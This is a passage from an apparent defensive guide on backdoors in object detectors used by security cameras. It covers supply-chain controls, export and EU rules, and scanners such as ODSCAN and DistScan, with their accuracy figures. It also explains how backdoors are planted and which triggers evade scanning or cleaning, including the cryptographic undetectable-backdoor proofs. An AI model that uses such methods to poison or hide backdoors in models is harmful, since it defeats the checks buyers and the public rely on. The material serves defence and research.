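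The routes also overlap. Smith and Ingram note that someone who breaks into an AI system can change the model's parameters, so a cyberattack may introduce a backdoor. Securing the cameras, the network and the model files makes several attacks harder at once, so buyers don't need to settle which is most likely before they act.

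## Controlling the sources of data, models and cameras

A backdoor can enter a detector at any point between the first training image and the latest update. The finished weights contain no record of where they came from, so to find out, a buyer has to ask for records that others kept while building and updating the detector.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker needs to control. To use a backdoor, an attacker normally needs to control some of the training data and the finished model's input. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the weights or the training software, particularly when a buyer outsources the training. Buyers can't control what people wear in front of a camera, so they have to concentrate on the data, software and weights.

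| Entry point | Main control | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | A hash for each image, checked at download | The image is the one the curator listed | The listed image was sound |
| Labelling firms | A second team relabels a random sample | False labels are not widespread | There are no false labels |
| Pretrained weights | The developer's signed statement of data and training | Who answers for the model | The statement is true and complete |
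| Outsourced training | Another team repeats the training from the same materials | The materials produce a working detector | The materials were clean |
| Model repositories | Official account, signature, weights-only file | The publisher released this file | The weights were clean |
| Insiders | Two people approve each change, and a log records it | Who made and approved the change | Both people were honest |
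| Cameras | Signed firmware, checked at start-up | The camera runs its maker's software | The maker's software is safe |
| Remote updates | Signature and a fresh acceptance test | The supplier sent it and it works on ordinary scenes | It contains no backdoor |

### Training images and labels

Some large image datasets contain only the web addresses of their pictures. If the owner of a domain lets it expire, somebody else can buy it and replace the pictures. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, estimates that buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000. For one dataset, the cost was $60. Detectors trained only on COCO are less exposed, because people usually download it as a fixed set of files. Open-vocabulary detectors often learn from captioned pictures gathered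 from the web, so their developers have more to check.

A dataset's curator can guard against later tampering by publishing a cryptographic hash for every picture, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so anyone who downloads the dataset can discard the pictures that no longer match. Hashes do not protect against a picture that somebody poisoned before the curator listed it.

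A labelling firm, or one of its employees, could give objects false labels or leave out their boxes. The buyer can have a second team relabel a random sample without seeing the first team's work. Dumitru and Spînu added 14,336 images to train their weapon detector. If an attacker had falsified the labels on 1% of them, a second team relabelling 300 images would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker had falsified only 0.1%, or about 14 images, the chance would be 26%. Relabelling also can't catch what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters the pictures but leaves the labels correct.

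A provenance record gives the history of each image: who collected it, where and when, who labelled it, and every later change. The NSA recommends keeping this history in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed. Even a cropped copy of an image gets a new entry. The ledger can't show that the first entry was true, however. The record is most useful after something goes wrong. If a developer learns that a labelling firm employed a saboteur, for example, it can find every image that person handled and every model trained on those images.

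Attacks on training data may already be happening. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, issued in March 2026 by agencies from eight countries, states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data. Its short case study names no victim, so it is hard to tell whether these attacks affect security cameras.

### Pretrained weights and outsourced training

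A detector can inherit a backdoor from the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which a tampered pretrained network passed its hidden behaviour to several models that other people built on it. A buyer who checks only the fine-tuning images would miss such a backdoor.

The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring anyone who supplies a dataset or a pretrained model to certify formally that it is free from *known* compromised data. An honest supplier could sign such a certificate and still unknowingly sell a backdoored model. The certificate is still useful because the supplier has to find out where its data came from before signing, and the buyer has a stronger claim if the statement is false.

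For outsourced training, the contract should give the buyer the images, labels, code, starting weights and settings, so that another team can repeat the training. If the process is exactly reproducible, a matching file hash proves that the delivered weights came from those materials. Training on graphics processors often gives slightly different weights each time, so the hashes may not match even if the first firm was honest. Comparing the two models on ordinary images doesn't help much, because a backdoor hardly affects the results on those images. The simplest solution is to install the second team's model and discard the first. This removes a backdoor that the first firm added during its own training run, but not one hidden in the shared images, code or starting weights.

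### Model repositories

Downloading from a public repository adds the risk of getting the wrong file. Attackers sometimes publish files under names very close to those of popular ones, so developers should use a link from the original developer rather than a search result. They should also prefer weights-only formats, which store numbers and can't run a program when loaded. These formats protect the computer from ordinary malware, but they don't protect the detector from a backdoor, because the backdoor is stored in the weights.

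Official sources can be compromised too. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre mentions a 2024 case in which people who installed a published AI library unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining software as well. The guidance doesn't name the library, but this happened to Ultralytics' YOLO package in December 2024. Attackers had got into the project's automated build process, so the malicious versions came out through the official channel. These versions contained ordinary malware, not a backdoor in the weights, but attackers could distribute backdoored weights the same way.

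### What a signed model file proves

A digital signature connects a file's hash to whoever holds a private key. Suppose a supplier trains a weapon detector on a poisoned dataset, and the detector does well in a clean test. The supplier then calculates the model file's hash and signs it with its private key. A school district later downloads the file, recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the supplier's public key.

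The check passes, which shows that the weights haven't changed since Wednesday. But the backdoor was added on Monday, so the district has received an exact copy of a backdoored model.

A signature stops some kinds of tampering and has no effect on others:

| What the attacker does | Signature check |
|---|---|
| Changes the file on the download server | Fails |
| Poisons the training images before signing | Passes |
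| Steals the private key, or persuades an insider to sign | Passes |
| Sends an old signed version with a known fault | Passes, unless the buyer also checks the version |
| Alters the weights in the computer's memory after loading | Passes |

Abbasi and colleagues cite research in which changing a single bit in a running model was enough to plant a backdoor. This attack requires access to the hardware or its memory, though, and someone with that much access to a camera system has easier ways to attack it.

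A plain hash is weaker than a signature. If the supplier publishes the hash on the same website as the model, an attacker who takes over the website can replace both. The buyer should get the supplier's public key separately, for instance when signing the contract.

Signing takes little effort and is worth requiring despite these limits. It rules out tampering between the supplier and the camera, and it gives investigators a fixed file to examine and a named signer. The supplier shouldn't let the person who trains a model sign it alone. A second person should check the training records first, so that a dishonest employee acting alone would have to deceive a colleague or get hold of the signing key to release a tampered model.

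### Lists of components

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that buyers require a software bill of materials, which lists the programs and libraries in a product, and an AI bill of materials, which covers models and data. For Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector, the AI list would include the YOLOv8 starting weights, the COCO dataset, the two public weapon datasets and the final weights, each with its version, source and hash. The software list would include the training library and the program that reads the video.

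These lists let a buyer respond quickly to newly discovered problems. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular set of pretrained weights, a district can search its component lists for the hash of those weights the same day, rather than having to ask the supplier, who may have to ask a subcontractor.

A component list is only the supplier's account of the product and can be wrong or incomplete. Suppliers of closed-source products may also refuse to name their datasets. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent assessor see the full list, while the buyer gets the hashes and a promise to be told if any component proves unsafe.

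### Hikvision and Dahua cameras

Many cameras now contain their own detector, so the camera's maker may also supply the model. The guidance from the eight countries recommends signing firmware, checking it each time the device starts, and managing devices over a separate network. These measures make it harder for outsiders to change a camera, but they do not protect against its maker.

The United States deals with that risk by restricting certain companies. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying video surveillance equipment from Hikvision and Dahua, two large Chinese manufacturers, for a range of security purposes. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before sale, stopped approving new models from them for those purposes, but older models stayed on the market.

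A notice of 26 June from the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026) extended the restrictions to importing and marketing those older models. The extension applies to equipment for public safety, government facilities and other national security purposes. Government facilities include buildings that local governments own or lease, which seems to cover public schools. Anyone who already has the cameras may keep using them.

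The FCC suspended the part of the ban that concerns protecting critical infrastructure, because a court had rejected its definition of "critical infrastructure" as too broad. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an FCC order adopted on 22 July, supplies a new definition, and the suspension ends when the definition takes effect. The order also closes a gap for cameras sold under other brands by denying approval to new devices that contain processing hardware from a listed company and would have been banned had that company made the whole device. The FCC has proposed, but not yet adopted, a requirement for lists of hardware and software components.

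Some dealers objected to the June ban. One told the FCC that Hikvision products brought in all of its annual revenue. The FCC replied that such losses don't outweigh the security risk, and that none of the comments disputed that risk.

Officials imposed these restrictions because of their judgements about the companies, not because anyone had found a backdoor in a detector. The restrictions are a sensible precaution against a hostile state putting pressure on a manufacturer. But a camera from a permitted brand can still run a model trained on poisoned data, so its buyer needs the same records.

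Districts that keep their older cameras have reason to ask whether the cameras will still get security updates. Under the July order, any change that a listed company makes to its equipment needs full certification. The FCC has made temporary exceptions for updates to foreign-made drones and routers, but the order describes no similar exception for Hikvision or Dahua cameras. Unpatched cameras are easier for any attacker to hack, so the rule could increase the risk of hacking even if it reduces other risks.

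### Treating an update as a new model

Many suppliers can replace the detector on every camera overnight. The new weights may come from different images, a different starting model or a different subcontractor, so the earlier acceptance test provides little evidence about them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep a register of approved model versions and to verify and test each new version before use. The NSA also calls for fresh checks whenever new data goes into a model.

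The contract should require the supplier to give notice of every model update and provide an updated component list and a signed file. The buyer should test the new version on a few cameras before installing it everywhere, and keep the previous version so that it can go back. Repeating the acceptance test mainly guards against ordinary faults, such as a higher miss rate in the dark, not against backdoors.

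Security patches for the camera's other software shouldn't have to wait for this process, because delay leaves known vulnerabilities unfixed. Suppliers can help by sending model updates and software patches separately.

The NSA suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually reflect changes in the world, while abrupt ones more often point to an attack. This is a poor guide to backdoors, because they hardly affect performance on ordinary inputs. A sudden fall in accuracy after an update is more likely to come from a bad training run than from deliberate tampering.

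### When to retrain

Retraining from trusted data makes sense when the buyer learns that a component was compromised, or when nobody can explain where a model came from and a capable enemy would want to defeat it. Reese and colleagues report that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved, so after a confirmed compromise, replacing the model is safer than repairing it.

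The new model should not start from the suspect weights, because a backdoor can partly survive retraining on clean images, as one did in the traffic-sign experiment. Starting from random weights avoids this problem but needs far more data, and the result may well be less accurate. For most buyers, a different pretrained model with better records is the practical choice. If a school's gun detector has no known problem but lacks a complete history, retraining could easily cause more missed guns than it prevents.

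### Adding a second detector

A second detector helps only if it has a separate origin. Two products with different brands may both have started from the same YOLO weights, and would then share any backdoor in them. Component lists are the best way to check for a shared origin. A second detector that uses a different type of sensor is better still, since a trigger designed for a video camera may not affect a radar.

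The way the system combines the detectors also matters. In the earlier example of a smuggler, a sound detector misses 5% of weapons and a backdoored one misses 90% when the trigger is present. Assuming the misses are independent, the options compare as follows:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Weapons missed when the trigger is present |
|---|---|
| Either of two detectors is enough | 4.5% |
| Both detectors must agree | 90.5% |
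| Two of three must agree, with one backdoored | 8.8% |

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but if one has a backdoor that makes it miss an object, the other's correct detection is ignored. Accepting an alarm from either detector avoids this, but can produce up to twice as many false alarms as using one detector if the two have similar rates. Requiring two out of three detectors to agree is a good compromise for anyone who can run three models of separate origin.

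Disagreements between the detectors are worth recording, although most will be ordinary errors. If one detector repeatedly misses people whom the other finds easily, somebody should look at what those people have in common.

### What a school district and a defence ministry can afford

A school district can't inspect training data and has little reason to try, because it is an unlikely target for a backdoor. But it can ask for signed models, component lists, notice of updates, the right to return to an earlier version and prompt reports of security incidents. These cost the district little beyond a lawyer's time, especially if several districts negotiate together.

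Testing updates is the main recurring cost. If the supplier releases four new models a year and each test takes three people ten hours each at $50 an hour, testing costs $6,000 a year, about 1% of the $560,000 that Baltimore County allocates for monitoring. A second detector on 7,000 cameras would be much harder to justify, because it would need roughly as much computing as the first and would produce its own false alarms. According to the guidance from the eight countries, running several models may be impractical for lower-risk uses. A district with spare money would do better to spend it on reviewers or better-placed cameras.

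A defence ministry faces enemies who can prepare for years, so it should pay for much more control over its data and models. It can collect and label its own images, train on its own computers, vet the staff, and keep a second model that a different team built from different data. This is expensive, but keeping good records would add relatively little to the cost for a ministry that already pays for data on the scale of the NGA's planned labelling contract.

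According to the Defense Daily commentary *Securing artificial intelligence is vital to new command control network*, the US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to secure its AI models and their training data. A Department of Defense guide sets out security priorities for each stage of an AI system's life, covering the model and the computers it runs on separately. Even a ministry can't fully vet everything it gets from outside, so Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful sourcing and provenance checks with monitoring of the model in use.

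### What the EU AI Act covers

NIST's taxonomy and the agencies' guidance are voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires suppliers to follow them. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their life. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to deceive the model. These duties cover most of the entry points described above, but the article doesn't prescribe particular controls such as signing or component lists.

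These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the start date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

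Many security detectors will remain outside the high-risk category even then. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that police systems for detecting objects such as weapons and suspicious parcels generally don't count as high-risk, because they assess things and not people. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose:

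| Use in the EU | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Police detection of weapons or suspicious parcels | Generally not high-risk, according to the draft |
| Detecting people for border control | High-risk |
| Identifying people at a distance by their faces | High-risk where the law allows it at all |
| Customs checks on goods | Normally not high-risk, according to the draft |
| Detecting intruders at a power station | High-risk if the detector counts as a safety component of the electricity supply |
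| Airport baggage screening | Separate aviation security rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account |
| Exclusively military, defence or national security use | Exempt from the whole Act |

The same person detector could therefore be high-risk on a border tower but not subject to these duties at a warehouse. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification, but adding face recognition can, because the Commission treats connected components as one system if their joint results influence a decision about an individual.

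The Commission's reasoning works for a system that sorts parcels, but it is less convincing for gun detection, because the police point their weapons at whoever is holding the object the detector assesses. The guidelines could still change, but under the current draft, a European city that buys a weapon detector can't rely on Article 15 to make the supplier guard against poisoned data, and will have to put that duty in the contract.

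## Checking a trained detector for a backdoor

When a supplier can't give a full history of a detector, the buyer can still examine the detector itself. Researchers have developed several ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. These methods are much more informative than a clean test, but they all miss some backdoors and can also flag models that have none.

The methods differ mainly in how much access they need:

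| Method | What the tester needs | When it runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights, and many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Before installation | A score for the model |
| Trigger inversion | The weights and a few clean images of each class | Before installation | A possible trigger |
| Class-mix comparison | Raw predictions, clean images and the class counts of the training data | Before installation | A score for the model |
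| Checking incoming images | Finished detections only | During use | A warning about an image |
| Cleaning incoming images | Finished detections only | During use | A corrected list of objects |

A defence ministry that has the detector's weights can use all five. A school with a closed-source product often sees only the alarms, so it would do better to ask the supplier for a scan by an independent laboratory.

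### Weight analysis

Adding a backdoor changes a network's weights, and the changes may leave a statistical pattern. To look for it, a tester collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and calculates summary statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. The tester then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart and runs it on the same statistics from the detector being checked, which doesn't have to process any images.

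Reese and colleagues report how well this worked in IARPA's TrojAI programme. They measure it by AUC, the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gives 1. One set of weight statistics scored 0.99 on a round of small malware classifiers but 0.75 on a round of object detectors. Larger networks have many weights that contribute little to their main task, so a backdoor can be spread thinly across those weights.

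The results also depend on how the model was trained. If the supplier fine-tuned a public model, the tester can subtract the original weights and study only the changes, which makes a backdoor much easier to find. Models trained from random starting weights are harder to compare because equivalent neurons end up in different places. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps with this. It raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one group of small image classifiers trained from random weights, but lowered it on some fine-tuned models. A tester therefore needs to know the model's training history to choose the right version of the method, but the buyers who most need a scan often lack that history.

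### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion is a search for an input that would act as a trigger. If one small patch makes a detector miss people in many different images, the detector may have a backdoor. The difficulty is the number of possibilities, since the tester doesn't know what the trigger looks like, where it goes or what mistake it causes. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *ODSCAN* (2024), describe a way to narrow the search, which needs the weights and about 20 clean images per class:

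1. The software pastes random patches on or near objects and records how the scores for other classes change. In a backdoored model, the class the attacker chose often scores unusually high, even though the patch isn't the real trigger. The software keeps the five most suspicious pairs of classes. It treats "background" as a class, so a backdoor that makes people vanish appears as a change from "person" to "background".
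2. For each pair, it adjusts a patch in small steps to make the suspected mistake more likely. It works on the raw boxes, because non-maximum suppression either keeps or deletes a box and gives no hint that the patch is getting closer. After a while, it concentrates on the boxes that have started to change.
3. It tests the finished patch on the clean images. It flags the model if the patch causes the mistake at least 60% of the time, with an average confidence of at least 0.8.

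The confidence requirement is there because patches can fool clean detectors too. On TrojAI's training models, the finished patches worked about 42% of the time on clean models and 85% on backdoored ones. In a small test with 12 clean models, dropping the requirement raised false positives from one to four.

A scan took about seven minutes per model on average, while several older inversion methods needed about 50 hours. The scan is faster because it makes assumptions about the trigger, mainly that it is a small, compact patch close to the object it affects. When Cheng and colleagues tried a trigger spread over the whole image, the patch the software found worked only 10% of the time, and the scan missed the backdoor.

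### TrojAI's object-detection rounds

TrojAI gives the best independent evidence on these methods, because NIST ran the submitted scanners on models the teams had never seen. Two of its rounds covered object detectors. Round 10 used two architectures, one dataset and two kinds of backdoor, which made the detector miss objects or mislabel them. Round 13 was harder, with three architectures, several datasets and two more kinds of backdoor, which made the detector report objects that weren't there or put bounding boxes in the wrong place.

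| Method | AUC in round 10 | AUC in round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Best entry from another team | 0.963 | 0.763 |
| Linear weight analysis | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.51 to 0.56 |
| Weight statistics | – | 0.75 |

The weight-analysis results may not come from exactly the same test models as the others, so small differences between the rows mean little. But linear weight analysis was about as good as ODSCAN in round 10 and hardly better than guessing in round 13, a fall far too large to be explained by different test models.

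Cheng and colleagues suspect that the winner of round 10 relied partly on patterns learned from known models, which was easy because the models were so similar. A buyer's situation is closer to round 13, or worse, because the buyer usually has one model and no backdoored examples to compare it with. Even ODSCAN's cut-offs of 60% and 0.8 came from TrojAI's training models. It caught 95% of the backdoors in those models and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones, but it could well do worse on an unfamiliar supplier's models.

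Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models got larger. They also found that a technique developed for one type of AI often failed on another until its developers reworked it.

### DistScan: comparing the class mix

Wang and colleagues proposed a simpler test, DistScan, in August 2026. During training, a detector learns roughly how common each class is. If 60% of the labelled objects are people, about 60% of its raw predictions on suitable clean images should be people. Training a backdoor into the detector disturbs this balance, even when the trigger is absent.

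The tester needs the raw predictions, meaning those made before non-maximum suppression, but not the weights. The supplier must also provide the number of labelled objects of each class in the training data. The test then works as follows:

1. Run the detector on clean images. For YOLOv5, these are whole images chosen at random. For Faster R-CNN, they are cut-out pictures of single objects, ten per class.
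2. Discard predictions with a confidence score below 0.0005, and count the rest by class.
3. Convert the counts into shares, and compare them with the shares in the training data.
4. Flag the model if the difference is above a threshold.

The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p is a class's share of the training data, q its share of the predictions and m the average of the two, then

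divergence = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

where Σ means adding up over all classes. Suppose a detector for three classes has these shares:

| Class | Training data, p | Predictions, q | Average, m | p ln(p/m) | q ln(q/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1094 | −0.0893 |
| Bag | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Knife | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1216 |

The last two columns add up to about 0.040 and 0.032, and the average of these totals is 0.036. The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms. Identical shares would give 0, and shares with no class in common would give the maximum, 0.693.

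Whether 0.036 is suspicious depends on what clean detectors of the same type score. The direction of the change also matters, because Wang and colleagues found that backdoors that give objects a false label raise that label's share, while those that make a class vanish lower its share. The extra knives could therefore point to a backdoor that labels other things as knives, or they could mean that the tester's images contained too many knives.

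In tests on 288 models, DistScan correctly classified an average of 97% as backdoored or clean. The tests covered the YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN detectors, two standard datasets, and three backdoors that affect the whole scene. It caught about 94% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged about 0.5% of the clean ones.

These results are better than a buyer could expect in practice. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models they were testing. They seem to have done this separately for each attack, because the same clean models produced a false positive in one comparison and none in another. A buyer has to choose one threshold without knowing which models are backdoored. The researchers also tried a threshold set from clean models alone, which is closer to a buyer's situation.

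Each combination of detector and dataset also had only 18 clean models, so the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 15% even if none of them produced a false positive.

On 360 further models, including YOLOv8, the transformer DETR and models with backdoors that affect single objects, the average AUC was 0.87. This is still useful but lower than the 0.91 to 1.00 in the main tests. An intruder needs the object detector to miss only one person, so 0.87 is probably the better guide for security.

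DistScan's accuracy depends heavily on its settings. When the researchers gave Faster R-CNN whole images instead of cut-out objects, accuracy on one dataset fell from 96% to 68%. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 caused a similar fall on the other dataset. To use DistScan on a new type of detector, a tester would first need known clean and backdoored models to find the right settings.

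DistScan also can't work on a detector with only one class. That class makes up 100% of both the training data and the predictions, so the divergence is always zero. Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector has a single class, and other gun detectors may well have only one too.

### Conflicting results for ODSCAN

Two research groups got different results for ODSCAN on a backdoor that gives every object in the scene the same false label. Cheng and colleagues tested it on 60 models, half of them clean, and it correctly classified 95% to 100% of them, depending on the architecture. When Wang and colleagues tested it, it classified every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50%.

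Wang and colleagues attribute ODSCAN's weaker results in their tests to its assumptions that the trigger is a patch of one colour and that the backdoor turns one particular class into another. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which ODSCAN recovered several more complicated patterns, although the researchers had given it the class the attacker chose. Each group trained its own models and got better results for its own method. Until someone else runs both scanners on the same new models, buyers shouldn't rely on either group's figures to predict how well a scanner will work on a supplier's detector.

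### Checking and cleaning incoming images

The remaining methods examine each incoming image instead of the model. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes one called TRACE. It makes copies of the image with altered backgrounds or foregrounds and measures how much the confidence scores vary. A trigger tends to dominate the result, so the scores for an image with a trigger vary unusually little when the background changes. When the foreground changes, scores vary less in clean images than in images with a trigger. TRACE combines the two measurements into a single score and uses it to flag suspicious images.

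A warning of this kind is most valuable when a backdoor hides an intruder from the detector, because otherwise the control room gets no alarm. But the base-rate problem applies here too. The example district with 7,000 cameras checks 4.2 million scenes a day. If a method wrongly flagged one scene in 1,000, staff would get 4,200 extra false warnings a day.

*ODPure* also tries to recover the correct detections. Its software makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using 15 kinds of damage such as blur, noise and artificial snow, each at three strengths. An image-restoration model then repairs the copies, and the detector processes all 45. Real objects tend to be detected in the same place in most copies, while the effects of a trigger are less consistent. The software groups overlapping boxes of the same class, discards groups with fewer than about ten boxes, and keeps the highest-scoring box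 from each remaining group.

The table shows the attack success rates across two detectors and two datasets. In the last column, the attacker has chosen a plain trigger that the damage is less likely to disrupt:

| Effect of the backdoor | Before cleaning | After cleaning | After cleaning, plain trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled objects | 88% to 95% | 1.5% to 17% | 53% to 73% |
| Vanished objects | 69% to 99.9% | 19% to 28% | 24% to 56% |
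| Invented objects | 65% to 99.8% | 0% | 37% to 57% |

The method hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary objects in the standard tests. It was weakest against attacks that make objects vanish, which matter most to a guard, though it still stopped most of them. According to the paper's main text, cleaning reduces the success of plain triggers by over 60%, but the detailed results don't support this. In one case the success rate fell only from 95% to 73%.

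Cleaning takes about 15 seconds per image on one graphics card. The example district would need 1,750 cards to clean one scene per camera per minute. An airport lane that handles 200 bags an hour has 18 seconds per bag, so one card would be just fast enough if each bag produced one image. However, the restoration model was trained on ordinary photographs, so it would need careful testing on X-rays before use to check that it doesn't alter the images of weapons.

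Cleaning only a sample of recorded frames overnight takes less computing. If the detector finds a person in the cleaned version of a frame but missed them in the original, somebody should look at the recording. Most such cases will be ordinary errors, but the comparison could reveal a backdoor that somebody uses repeatedly.

### Natural trojans

A scanner can also flag a natural trojan, one of the unplanted weaknesses that Reese and colleagues describe, so a positive result is harder to interpret. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a patch covering part of a road sign made the detector mistake it for another sign 60% of the time. The two signs already looked alike, and the patch hid some of the difference.

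One TrojAI team developed Ex-Ray, which checks whether a weakness in an image classifier is natural or a backdoor. It compares the changes that a patch causes inside the network with the ordinary differences between the two classes the patch makes it confuse. For example, if the patch only supplies features that normally distinguish a wallet from a handgun, the weakness is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one backdoor scanner by 17% to 41% and of another by 25%, mainly by removing false positives.

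A natural weakness should be fixed with better training images, but a planted backdoor requires investigating the supplier and everyone who handled the model. Treating every strange patch as sabotage would waste a lot of effort and could ruin an honest supplier.

### What a positive result means

Suppose that 1% of models are backdoored, and that a scanner flags 97% of backdoored models and 3% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, the scanner flags 97 of the 100 backdoored models and 297 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 97 of the 394 flagged models, or about 25%, are backdoored.

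| Share of models with a backdoor | Chance that a flagged model has one | Chance that an unflagged model has one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 0.34% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.0003% |

Nobody knows which row applies to security detectors. The lack of confirmed cases suggests a lower row for an ordinary buyer, but a higher one may apply to a ministry that a hostile state has targeted.

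The false-positive rate matters as much here as it does for gun alarms. DistScan averaged 94% detection and 0.5% false positives. At those rates, if 1% of scanned models were backdoored, about two-thirds of flagged models would be backdoored. But 18 clean models are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 15%, at which only 6% of flagged models would be backdoored.

The last column of the table also understates the risk, because it assumes that attackers use the kinds of backdoor on which researchers tested the scanner. If the base rate were 1% and half of all backdoors were of a kind the scanner never detects, an unflagged model would still have a 0.5% chance of containing one. The scan would roughly halve the risk instead of cutting it to a thirtieth.

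### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors escape every efficient test, meaning roughly any test a computer could finish in a realistic time.

One of their proofs covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, like those that suppliers put on model files. The backdoored classifier gives its normal answer unless the input contains a valid signature. To find even one input on which it differs from the clean classifier, a tester would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signatures are secure. The method works for any classifier, but it assumes that secure signatures exist, which nobody has proved, although everyday internet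 security depends on them. A tester who can see inside the network might notice the part that checks signatures.

Another proof covers testers who have the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower group of models. These include models trained with random Fourier features, a method that starts by drawing a large set of random numbers. The attacker tampers only with those numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones is as hard as solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

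Neither proof is about object detectors, and the stronger one doesn't cover YOLO or Faster R-CNN. A signature hidden in an image must also reach the model exactly intact, so the noise and blur of a real camera would probably destroy it. The proofs therefore don't show that ODSCAN or DistScan will fail against the backdoors researchers have planted in detectors so far. But they do mean that a supplier who offers a scan as a guarantee is promising too much, especially if the scan used only the model's outputs.

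### Removing a backdoor

Fine-tuning a detector on clean images does not always remove a backdoor. When Cheng and colleagues tried it on small detectors with five classes, it removed a backdoor that moved bounding boxes, but not backdoors that made the detectors mislabel objects or report objects that weren't there. Dunnett and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning often failed to remove the BadDet+ backdoor.

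Trigger inversion allows a better repair. Cheng and colleagues pasted the patches that ODSCAN had found onto clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the detectors on these images. This cut the success rate of all three backdoors to almost zero with little loss of accuracy. The repair depends on finding a patch very close to the real trigger, and a model may contain more than one trigger.

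TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack's success removed) × (share of the model's accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. In a round on language models, the best entry scored 0.52. NIST could calculate the score because it knew the triggers, but a buyer doesn't know them and so can't measure how much of a backdoor is left. This is the strongest reason to replace a suspect model instead of repairing it.

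### What to do after a scan

Before scanning a new model, the tester should compare the network's structure with the published design. Reese and colleagues describe this comparison as relatively straightforward, and it can expose added components. The tester should then run the scanner on several clean models of the same type and use their scores to set the threshold before looking at the new model's result.

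If the scanner flags the model:

1. Keep an untouched copy and its hash, and postpone installation. If the model is already in use, add human monitoring or a detector of separate origin at the most important places.
2. Repeat the scan with different clean images. If the result changes, the images or settings may be the cause.
3. Run a scanner that works in a different way. In the 1% example, a flag from a second scanner with the same error rates would raise the chance of a backdoor from 25% to 91%, if the two scanners' errors were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be lower.
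4. If trigger inversion produced a patch, try it on a detector of separate origin. A patch that fools both is more likely to be a natural weakness.
5. Ask the supplier for the training records and look for an innocent explanation, such as an unusual mix of classes.
6. If the result is still unexplained, compare the cost of replacing the model with the harm it could do. At a 25% chance of a backdoor, replacement is worthwhile if keeping a backdoored model would cost, on average, more than four times as much as replacing it.

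A defence ministry will nearly always meet that last condition, but a school might not, because it is a much less likely target. Before installation, though, switching to another model is often cheap enough that a school doesn't need to work out whether it meets the condition.

The buyer can install the model if the scanner doesn't flag it, it has passed the acceptance test and its records are in order. The buyer should record the scan result along with the scanner's version, its settings and the kinds of backdoor it can detect, and scan again after every model update. For a high-value site, keeping the old model files and some recorded video is also worthwhile, so that testers can recheck them when better scanners appear.
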